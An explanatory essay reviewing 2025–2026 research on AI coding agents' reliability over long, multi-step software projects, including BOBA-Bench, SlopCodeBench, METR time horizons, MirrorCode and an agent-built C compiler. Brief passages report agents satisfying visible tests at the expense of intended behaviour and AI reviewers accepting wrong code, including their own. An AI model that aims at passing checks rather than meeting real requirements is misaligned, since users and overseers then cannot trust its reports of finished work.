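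Some questions about what a program should do can only be answered by a person. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) describes Python libraries that a language model wrote to replace existing ones. Two of them met their own specifications but did badly on tests that people had written separately. A file-locking library passed none of 13 tests, and a library for retrying failed operations passed 7 of 36. The specifications had left names and data types open, and the model used different ones from the people who wrote the tests. More testing against the same specifications would not have revealed the mismatch. The most effective remedy in the study was to settle the required behaviour before generating any code, and to have a person answer questions about the specification. For the messaging service, one such question would be whether a search up to 14 May includes the 14th.

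## How undetected mistakes affect later work

Suppose the agent never notices that the messaging service's search leaves out the last day of a date range. The user then asks for a button that deletes all messages from a chosen period. If the agent reuses the search code, the button will miss the last day's messages, even if the new code has no bugs. The agent might instead write the deletion code separately and avoid the problem, or find the old bug and fix it.

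In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how often such mistakes spoil later work. They developed a benchmark, BOBA-Bench, at Amazon and released it in November.

### Twenty requests in a row

BOBA-Bench has 280 chains from 140 public Python projects. Each chain has 20 consecutive requests for the same codebase. Cuadron and Gupta grouped the developers' changes in each project's history so that every group contained both new code and new tests. A language model wrote a specification for each group from its tests, and models from three families had to agree that the specification covered everything the tests check.

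The projects are small. The median chain starts with a codebase of 1,232 lines, and the developers added 2,177 lines over the 20 requests. By the end, the agent has written much of the program, so a chain is much like building a project in stages.

Each request starts a new conversation. The agent receives the specification and the code as it stood after the previous request, and it can run the program and any tests it finds in the code. After it submits, hidden tests check the new behaviour and everything that should already work. The agent is not shown the results, and the next request follows even if some tests fail.

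A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test, even if the agent broke something along the way. It counts as flawless if the agent also got every request right the first time and never broke a test that had passed. The table gives averages over eight attempts per chain, except for the last column, which covers first attempts.

| Model | Complete chains | Flawless chains | Requests complete within chains |
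|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 66.2% |

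On average, the models completed 51% of the chains, and just under 40% were flawless. Cuadron and Gupta report that the same models complete about 95% of the requests taken one at a time. That figure may be slightly high. It is close to the 94% average from an experiment in which each request started from the developers' own code, but that experiment excluded 40 to 64 of the 140 projects for each model because the model had never got a long enough series of earlier requests right.

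The rates of 66% to 84% in the last column are lower mainly because of how the benchmark counts completed requests. A request within a chain counts as complete only if no test from an earlier request still fails afterwards. If an agent gets request 3 wrong and never repairs it, requests 4 to 20 all count as incomplete, even if the new code is correct. Across all models, 73% of first attempts left the code with no failing tests, 18% left only an old failure in place, and just under 9% introduced a new one.

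### What compounding explains

In a chain with no failures so far, each request has about a 3% to 6% chance of causing the first one, depending on the model. If that chance stays constant, the pⁿ formula predicts that the best models will complete 0.97²⁰ = 54% of 20-request chains without a failure, and the weakest 0.94²⁰ = 29%. Predictions using each model's exact rate are 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points above the results of the first attempts.

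The formula stops counting at the first failure, so it leaves out any effect of one mistake on the next. At a 95% success rate per request, only 36% of chains would be flawless even if no mistake affected later work. Compounding alone is therefore enough to explain why most chains are not flawless. Cuadron and Gupta instead attribute the drop from 95% of requests to 51% of chains to mistakes that agents miss and then build on.

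More chains are complete than flawless because agents sometimes repair old mistakes. Something broke in 1,697 of the 2,800 first attempts, but the final code still passed every test in 360 of those (21%). An undetected mistake affects how much else goes wrong after the first failure and whether the project recovers.

Some chains are also much harder than others. On the first attempt, all ten models completed 46 of the 280 chains, and no model completed 44 others. The rate of first failures stays level or rises along the chain, even though it should fall as the hardest chains drop out of the count. So the later requests are probably somewhat harder.

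### Agent-written code and unverified code

An agent may fail a request because its earlier code is hard to build on, or because that code contains a mistake. To separate these causes, Cuadron and Gupta had each agent implement several requests, retrying each one until it passed the hidden tests. The agent then attempted the next request eight times starting from its own verified code and eight times starting from the developers' code.

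The success rate was about one percentage point lower when building on agents' code than on human code. Across eleven models, the difference ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher, and it was statistically significant only for Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. Verified agent-written code is nearly as good a base as human code, at least for the next request.

Models fail more often, however, when the code already contains an unnoticed mistake. In a second experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, five models continued after an undetected failure as if the request had succeeded. The next request then failed 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 17% after a verified success. These rates include only failures of the next request's own tests, so the old mistake was not counted twice.

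Part of this increase occurs because the requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. To account for this, three of the models attempted the same requests starting from the developers' code.

| Model | Failures after a verified request | Failures after an unrepaired miss | Failures on those same requests, starting from the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
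| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

Harder requests account for about half of the increase in failure rate for Claude Fable 5, more than a third for GPT-6 Astra and none for Kimi K3. The faulty code accounts for the remaining 9, 15 and 19 percentage points, respectively. The 9 points for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the failure rate at least doubled for the other two models. Starting a new conversation on the same faulty code did not help, so the problem lies in the code rather than the earlier conversation.

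In the main experiment, Claude Opus 5 also succeeded less often as failures accumulated: on 95.8% of requests when no earlier request was failing, 92.2% when one was, and 61.1% when three or more were. Difficult chains of requests have more failures anyway, so this trend exaggerates the effect of each failure.

### Why requests fail

Cuadron and Gupta had a language model assign a cause to each of the 4,787 requests that introduced a new failure. Regressions were the most common cause, accounting for 28% of all failures (and 44% of first failures). In another 14% the agent left out part of the specification, in 11% the new code computed the wrong result, and in 7% the new code worked but the program never reached it.

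In nearly nine out of ten regressions that broke an existing hidden test, the agent had damaged its own earlier work. One example comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators (labels written above a function). Two of them had to create a command even when used alone. Request 9 asked for a way to combine the three. GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for behaviour to preserve, found that the decorators were new, and redesigned them on that basis. The combined form worked, but a decorator used alone no longer created a command. Across all models, 12 of the 24 graded attempts at this request avoided the mistake.

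Another case shows how the benchmark's set-up can encourage regressions. Claude Fable 5 was working on the library lkml and had correctly followed two requests to write a name without a colon after it. Two old tests in the project still expected the colon. During the unrelated request 4, the agent saw these tests fail and added the colon, which broke the two earlier requests. The original developers had updated the tests, but BOBA-Bench hides the updated versions and instructs agents not to change any tests.

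Developers usually keep the tests for finished features in the codebase. When Cuadron and Gupta left the tests for earlier requests visible, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 succeeded on the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often, partly because the tests revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on. A gain of 4 points, such as lowering the failure rate per request from 6% to 2%, would raise the share of chains with no failures from 29% to 67%. A team that keeps reliable tests for every feature would probably see fewer chains go wrong than BOBA-Bench's results suggest.

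Agents ran their own tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed almost as often as the rest.

Flaws in the benchmark may have caused some failures. The first model judge flagged a possible faulty test or specification in a third of the cases. A second model reran these and other unresolved cases and found 795, a sixth of all failures, in which the tests were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. If unfair tests also caused a sixth of the first failures, removing them would raise the average share of flawless chains to about 46%. This estimate is rough because two model judges agreed on the exact cause only 55% of the time in an earlier check, and no person has yet reviewed the specifications.

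### Agents as reviewers

A second agent might find mistakes that the first misses in its own work. Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models, and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written each one. They could run the code and write tests before accepting or rejecting each implementation.

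The reviewers were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 19% of pairs.

At these rates, both models would be poor filters. If an agent submitted 100 pieces of work and 95 were correct, GPT-6 Astra would reject about three of the five wrong ones and about 55 of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 would reject about one wrong one and seven correct ones.

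The GPT reviewers also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models, although they were not told which code was theirs. A model that misreads a specification when writing code may misread it the same way when reviewing that code.

The test was hard because each wrong implementation had already got past the agent that wrote it, and some failed only because of a regression or an overly strict test that a reviewer was unlikely to notice. Some of the supposedly correct code may also have been faulty, as Yao and colleagues found on other benchmarks, so a strict reviewer may sometimes have been right to reject code that passed the hidden tests.

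### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta next tested how much an agent gains from minimal feedback. Whenever the code failed a test for the current request or an earlier one, they started a new conversation with the same specification and told the agent that external verification had failed, but not what was wrong. The agent had one round to repair the code before the next request.

This raised the average share of complete chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 points for GLM-5.3, which rose from 46.4% to 68.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 still had the best result, at 73.9%. For three of the ten models, the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

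Repairs also raised the share of chains with at least one regression by 3 to 9 percentage points, apparently because an agent in a new conversation has to work out again how the code functions before changing it.

More specific feedback helps an agent repair more of its mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its misses in one round when the message named the failing tests, compared with 16.8% when it didn't. Repeating the message without the names for up to four rounds raised the repair rate to only 28.8%. A user who reports that a search leaves out the last day is therefore likely to get further than one who keeps saying the search is wrong.

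A successful repair seems to remove the risk to later work. In runs that kept the whole chain of requests in one conversation, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a repaired mistake and 23% to 31% after an unrepaired one. Agents probably repair the easier mistakes, so the repair may not account for the whole difference. Still, the difference is a good reason for users to test each feature before asking for the next one.

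A reviewer may also flag correct work as wrong. In an experiment with 100 chains, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 76% of them with accurate warnings and 69% with no warnings. When every second correct submission also received a warning, it completed 67%. A reviewer such as GPT-6 Astra, which rejects more than half of correct code, could therefore cancel out the benefit of correct warnings.

When only one in ten correct submissions was rejected, the results were at most 7 points higher or lower than with accurate messages. But needless repairs broke working code in 4% to 11% of cases in a new conversation, compared with fewer than 2% in a continuous one.

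### How the code itself changes

Hidden tests show what a program does but not how hard it is to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) also measured how code changes as agents keep extending it. The benchmark, first released in March, has 36 hand-written problems with three to eight stages each, or 196 stages in all. The agent starts from an empty workspace, and at each later stage it must extend its own code in a new conversation.

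In one problem, an agent builds a tool for searching source code. At first the tool only has to find exact text and simple patterns in Python files. Later stages add two more languages, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic corrections and then three more languages. If the agent writes the first version for Python alone, it will have to rewrite a lot of it. It can add languages easily if it keeps the search separate from the code that handles each language.

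A stage counts as solved only if the program passes all the new tests and all those from earlier stages. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of the stages, and no model solved every stage of any problem. Newer models have barely improved on this. Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the research, lists GPT-6 Astra at 16.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 14.3% each on its *Software Engineering* leaderboard.

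These scores are far below those on BOBA-Bench, where GPT-5.6 Sol completed 72% of the requests. One likely reason is that the BOBA-Bench specifications should cover every tested behaviour, whereas in SlopCodeBench the agent has to infer some special cases. Earlier mistakes also lower the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol passed all the new tests at 32.1% of the stages, but an earlier test was failing at more than half of those stages.

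Orlanski and colleagues used two measures of code quality. The first, structural erosion, shows how far a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function, so that every extra "if" adds one. Each function f then receives a weight, called its mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Here CC is the cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

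erosion = mass of functions with CC > 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose the messaging service has three 16-line functions, each with a complexity of 4, and one 100-line function with a complexity of 15. Each small function has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, and the large one has a mass of 15 × √100 = 150. Erosion is 150/198, or 76%.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

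Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding code to its program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, while its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, the function contained nearly identical code for each of seven settings, which one shared function could have handled.

Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 human-written Python projects. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the human projects. The agents' code also got worse about five to seven times as fast per step. This comparison is less reliable, because a step was a whole new stage for the agents but the interval between two sampled changes for the human projects. The agents also wrote small tools from scratch, while many of the human projects were large and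 well established.

Current models still write eroded code. Snorkel AI lists erosion scores of 0.56 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 0.49 in the original experiments.

### Is agent-written code a poor foundation?

BOBA-Bench measured whether the next request succeeded and found that verified agent code was almost as good a base as human code. SlopCodeBench found that agent code was about twice as eroded as human code and became worse with each extension. Both findings can hold because erosion barely correlates with success on the next request. In SlopCodeBench, the correlation between a program's erosion and the share of tests it passed at the next stage was −0.018.

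When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, such as oversized functions, its code became much cleaner, with average erosion falling from 0.49 to 0.21. But the share of stages it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Two other models solved about as many stages as before or slightly fewer. In most cases, the code started out better but still declined.

Eroded code seems to make later work more expensive, though the correlation between erosion and the cost of the next stage was weak, at 0.167. Program length predicted cost better, with a correlation of 0.502. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and end of a problem. Cuadron and Gupta did not compare the cost of building on agent code with that of building on human code, so their result does not rule out that agent code is more expensive to extend.

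The BOBA-Bench result may also not apply to projects that an agent designs by itself. Each chain begins with human-written code, and the specifications name the modules, classes and functions that the tests use, so the agent's code follows part of a human design. In SlopCodeBench, the agent chooses the whole internal structure. Nobody has compared verified agent code with human code under those conditions, where a poor early decision could make a larger difference than one percentage point.

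## How success falls as projects get larger and longer

Each request in a chain makes the program larger, but not every kind of growth makes the program harder to build.

### Four measures of size

A larger project may take a programmer more time, contain more lines of code, have more requirements, or have more dependencies between its parts. Suppose users of the messaging service want 20 new display settings, such as the text size and the colour of each button. These add 20 requirements and several hundred lines of code, but no setting depends on another, so a programmer could repeat the same pattern 20 times in a morning. Letting users change their names adds one requirement and perhaps 30 lines, but it could take days if the service records senders by name, because many parts would depend on the name.

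Lines of code are the easiest measure of a project's size, but they can be misleading. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, lists a tool that selects and reorders table columns at 87,000 lines, and Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files, at 61,000. The first figure presumably covers a larger toolkit containing the tool. An agent may also need far less code than the original programmers did, and code length was not strongly related to success in E2E-SWE.

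The number of requirements depends on how finely someone divides them. Account deletion, for example, could be one requirement or five. Dependencies are even harder to count, because two parts that never call each other may use the same stored data.

Human working time reflects all three, since a programmer needs longer when there is more to write, understand or connect. It also depends on the programmer, and it doesn't always predict what a model can do. In a note on the limits of its own method, METR (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, did not correlate with a model's success, even though price should roughly follow the hours a job takes.

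### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares very different tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long the model itself can work, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

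METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. An agent then makes six attempts at each task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write this curve is

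P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of March 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, according to Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Those two values put b at about 1. The curve then predicts that the model would complete 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon.

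METR counts work as one long task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The 20 display settings would also count as short tasks, but repairing a complex system can be a long task when each fix reveals a new fault.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. The original study had found a doubling time of seven months, or a little more than threefold growth in a year.

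METR needed the harder tasks because the strongest models could already do nearly all of the old ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and the times humans needed for them were more often guessed than measured. In May 2026, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on that set.

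The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically off by as much as two people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of 27 hours could then really be 12 or 62 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

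The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates the relationship using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but increased steadily for longer ones. A model therefore has to improve much more to go from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks than from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

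Even a precise horizon doesn't reliably predict whether a model will complete a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Those tasks were similar in length, so something other than length made the difference.

### A constant rate of failure

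Ord proposed a simple explanation for the lower success on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the earlier pⁿ formula, except that n now counts minutes of human work instead of behaviours. The agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by the horizon h. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete half of 27-hour tasks, a quarter of 54-hour tasks and an eighth of 81-hour tasks.

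To find the longest task that the agent completes with probability p, solve for t:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

With h = 27 hours, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 27 × 0.322 = 8.7 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of 27 × 0.0145 = 0.39 hours, or about 23 minutes. An agent that succeeds half the time on a job of just over three working days would therefore be 99% reliable only on jobs of under half an hour. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach 27 hours in about six months and the 99% horizon in about 22 months.

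Ord took the rough fit between a constant failure rate and METR's early data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, any of which can ruin the result, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks at the 1.5-hour mark and more than 20% at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would predict about 6%. This may be because people correct more of their mistakes, or because the data combine people of different ability and the best of them succeed on long tasks.

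In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the assumption of a constant rate after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every model had a k clearly below 1, usually around 0.6, while the value for people was about 0.37. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout a task, but about the same k.

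The table compares what the three curves imply for a model with a 27-hour horizon, assuming typical values for the second and third.

| Curve | Task length for 99% success | Task length for 80% success | Success on a 108-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 23 minutes | 8.7 hours | 6% |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 1.4 minutes | 4.1 hours | 20% |
| METR's logistic curve (b = 1) | 16 minutes | 6.8 hours | 20% |

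The later data therefore suggest that agents do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought, but worse on short ones. The logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, though Ord finds the Weibull more plausible in principle. In the fits Ord compares, their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could distort it.

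The failure rate can appear to fall during a task because some tasks are harder per minute than others, even if agents don't become more careful as they work. An agent then fails most of the hard tasks whatever their length and completes many of the easy ones even when they are long. This flattens the average success curve, just as a failure rate that fell during each task would. GPT-5's results fit this explanation, since it always solved some tasks and never solved others of similar length.

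In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues found evidence that failure rates instead rise during a task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and had them look up words and add their numbers to a running total. The models didn't have to plan or use outside knowledge, yet their accuracy per step fell as the run continued. It fell further when the researchers put wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

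Those models are now old, and adding numbers is very different from building software. In a software project, an error can remain in the code after it is no longer in the conversation. In BOBA-Bench, starting a new conversation did not help agents that had to build on faulty code.

### MirrorCode

METR's tasks rarely amount to a whole program. To find the largest project an agent can complete alone, METR worked with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes the resulting benchmark of 25 existing programs, from small command-line tools to programming-language interpreters. As in ProgramBench, the agent can run the original program but cannot read its code, and has to write a new version without internet access.

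Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent can see about two-thirds of them on average, and a tool lets it run its code against those any number of times. A task counts as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test, including the hidden ones.

According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate in June 2026, at 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 32%. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool.

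The benchmark sorts its programs into small, medium and large. All the models reliably rebuilt small ones, such as a tool that generates identification codes. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large tasks, but Clark quotes the researchers as writing that models rebuilt large programs, and that Opus 4.7 rebuilt Pkl. The discrepancy may arise because the researchers also describe some near-perfect programs as successful.

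One of these is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees. The original has about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands, and Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one about date annotations, so under the strict rule they count as failures.

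Across all models and attempts, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and another four had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. These figures are higher than the 56% because a program needs only one good attempt by any model to be counted. The hardest program was ruff, which checks and formats Python code. Models also struggled with a mathematics package and a library that checks whether emails are genuine.

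An agent worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. Epoch AI notes that many benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even for tasks that would take a person weeks.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses a harder set of tasks, so its scores can't be compared with the 56%. It leaves out the small programs, and agents rebuild each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. Epoch AI runs each of the 30 tasks three times, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, and reports the average share of perfect solutions. The 19-day run would exceed the seven-day limit. Models released since June may well have passed Opus 4.7, but Epoch AI still says the benchmark isn't fully solved.

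The original programs are public, so the models may have memorised some of the code. Epoch AI tested for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they had partly memorised. Memorisation can't explain all the successes, though it may have contributed to some.

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) makes a different objection, that most of MirrorCode's programs are collections of standard functions with little architecture, so an agent can build them piece by piece. If so, MirrorCode overstates how well agents handle large projects whose parts all depend on each other. A toolkit with 40 separate commands does seem easier to divide than a messaging service where account deletion affects every part. The objection applies less to an interpreter, because a change to how it reads or stores values can affect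 every program it runs.

### Why ProgramBench found so little success

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks in MirrorCode but none in ProgramBench, although the tasks in the two benchmarks are very similar. Stricter scoring does not explain the gap, because both benchmarks require every test to pass and MirrorCode also requires identical output. The number of hidden tests does not explain it either, at least for the MirrorCode task gotree. If a third of gotree's 2,001 tests are hidden, it has about 667 hidden tests, close to the median of 770 in ProgramBench.

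ProgramBench stopped agents after six hours, while MirrorCode allowed a billion tokens per attempt, or more for the largest programs, and in June had no time limit. The 14-hour gotree run would have exceeded ProgramBench's limit. But ProgramBench's agents nearly always stopped on their own before six hours, so extra time alone would probably have changed little.

The visible tests are probably more important because an agent can see from them that it isn't finished. If 30 of gotree's tests still fail, the agent has 30 specific failures to work on. An agent in ProgramBench could get the same information by comparing its program with the original, but it would first have to think of the right inputs. In TestSuiteBench, access to the original program hardly helped GPT-5.6 Sol catch more planted faults, because it still chose too few inputs that revealed them.

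Visible tests also specify what the program must do. The documentation for a large program may mention hundreds of options, and the tests show which of them matter and how much detail each needs. So some of the difference between the benchmarks may come from a clearer specification rather than better checking.

The two benchmarks also contain different programs, and ProgramBench includes very large ones such as FFmpeg. The size of those programs can't explain why Opus 4.7 failed to complete even the small tools there. An experiment that kept the programs the same and varied only the budget or the tests would settle the question better. The closest evidence comes from NL2Repo-Bench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed six times as many libraries when it could see the tests.

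### A C compiler with 100,000 lines

Agents have also built a much larger program when they had good automatic checks. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Anthropic, February 2026), the researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents wrote it in the programming language Rust, without internet access, over about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of code and cost just under $20,000.

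The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, and it passes about 99% of the tests in most standard C compiler test suites. Those suites already existed, and the agents could run them throughout the project. Carlini spent much of his effort on the tests and their feedback, because an agent working alone will solve the problem the tests define, even if it is not the intended one.

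Linux was a harder test because it is one enormous program. When it failed to run, all 16 agents found the same fault, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so different agents could look for different faults at the same time.

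The agents' compiler relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced ran more slowly than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Late in the project, new features and bug fixes often broke existing features, even after Carlini introduced stricter automatic checks for every change. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what the model could do.

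This is a single project without a comparison, so it can't show how often such attempts succeed. C compilers are also an unusually favourable case, because they have a written standard, decades of tests and existing compilers to compare against, and the model had probably seen the code of several in training.

### Size or missing checks

Within a single benchmark, larger tasks are clearly harder, with success falling as human time increases in METR's data and as program size increases in MirrorCode. Between benchmarks, however, size is a poor guide to difficulty, as gotree shows. Suppose Opus 4.7 had a time horizon of 24 hours, twice the estimate for Opus 4.6. With b = 1, METR's curve would give it a 23% chance of completing a two-week (80-hour) job and a 3% chance of completing a 17-week job. Yet according to Clark, both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree almost perfectly in several programming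 languages, for $100 to $400 each.

The comparison is rough because nobody measured how long people take to rebuild gotree, and METR might count parts of the toolkit as separate tasks. But if length were the main obstacle, near-perfect versions should have been rare.

Agents can fail on much smaller jobs when checks are missing. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole rather than by an automatic rule. In one of the November report's judgement-based tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In the same month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI, and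 none met the standard expected of an employee. Most of this work is not programming, and people may judge it more strictly than a test would. Still, the same generation of models usually matches or beats skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, where a program can check the result.

The lack of checks is therefore the better predictor of failure for projects up to perhaps the size of gotree, provided the agent has a large enough budget. Good checks let an agent find and repair its faults one at a time, so success no longer depends on getting every part right at the first attempt. Without them, each extra requirement or dependency adds another fault the agent may never notice.

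Larger projects remain harder even when agents can check their work. Opus 4.7 failed on many of the larger programs in MirrorCode even though it could see most of their tests, and the C compiler became harder to change as it grew. Tests also usually come with a precise description of what the program should do, and a reference program such as GCC provides both, so it is hard to say how much agents gain from checking their work and how much from knowing exactly what to build.

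A new messaging service might need only 2,000 lines, an eighth as many as gotree, but the agent would start without a reference program or any tests. Even a short list of examples from the user, such as what each inbox should contain after someone deletes an account, would give the agent something to check its work against.
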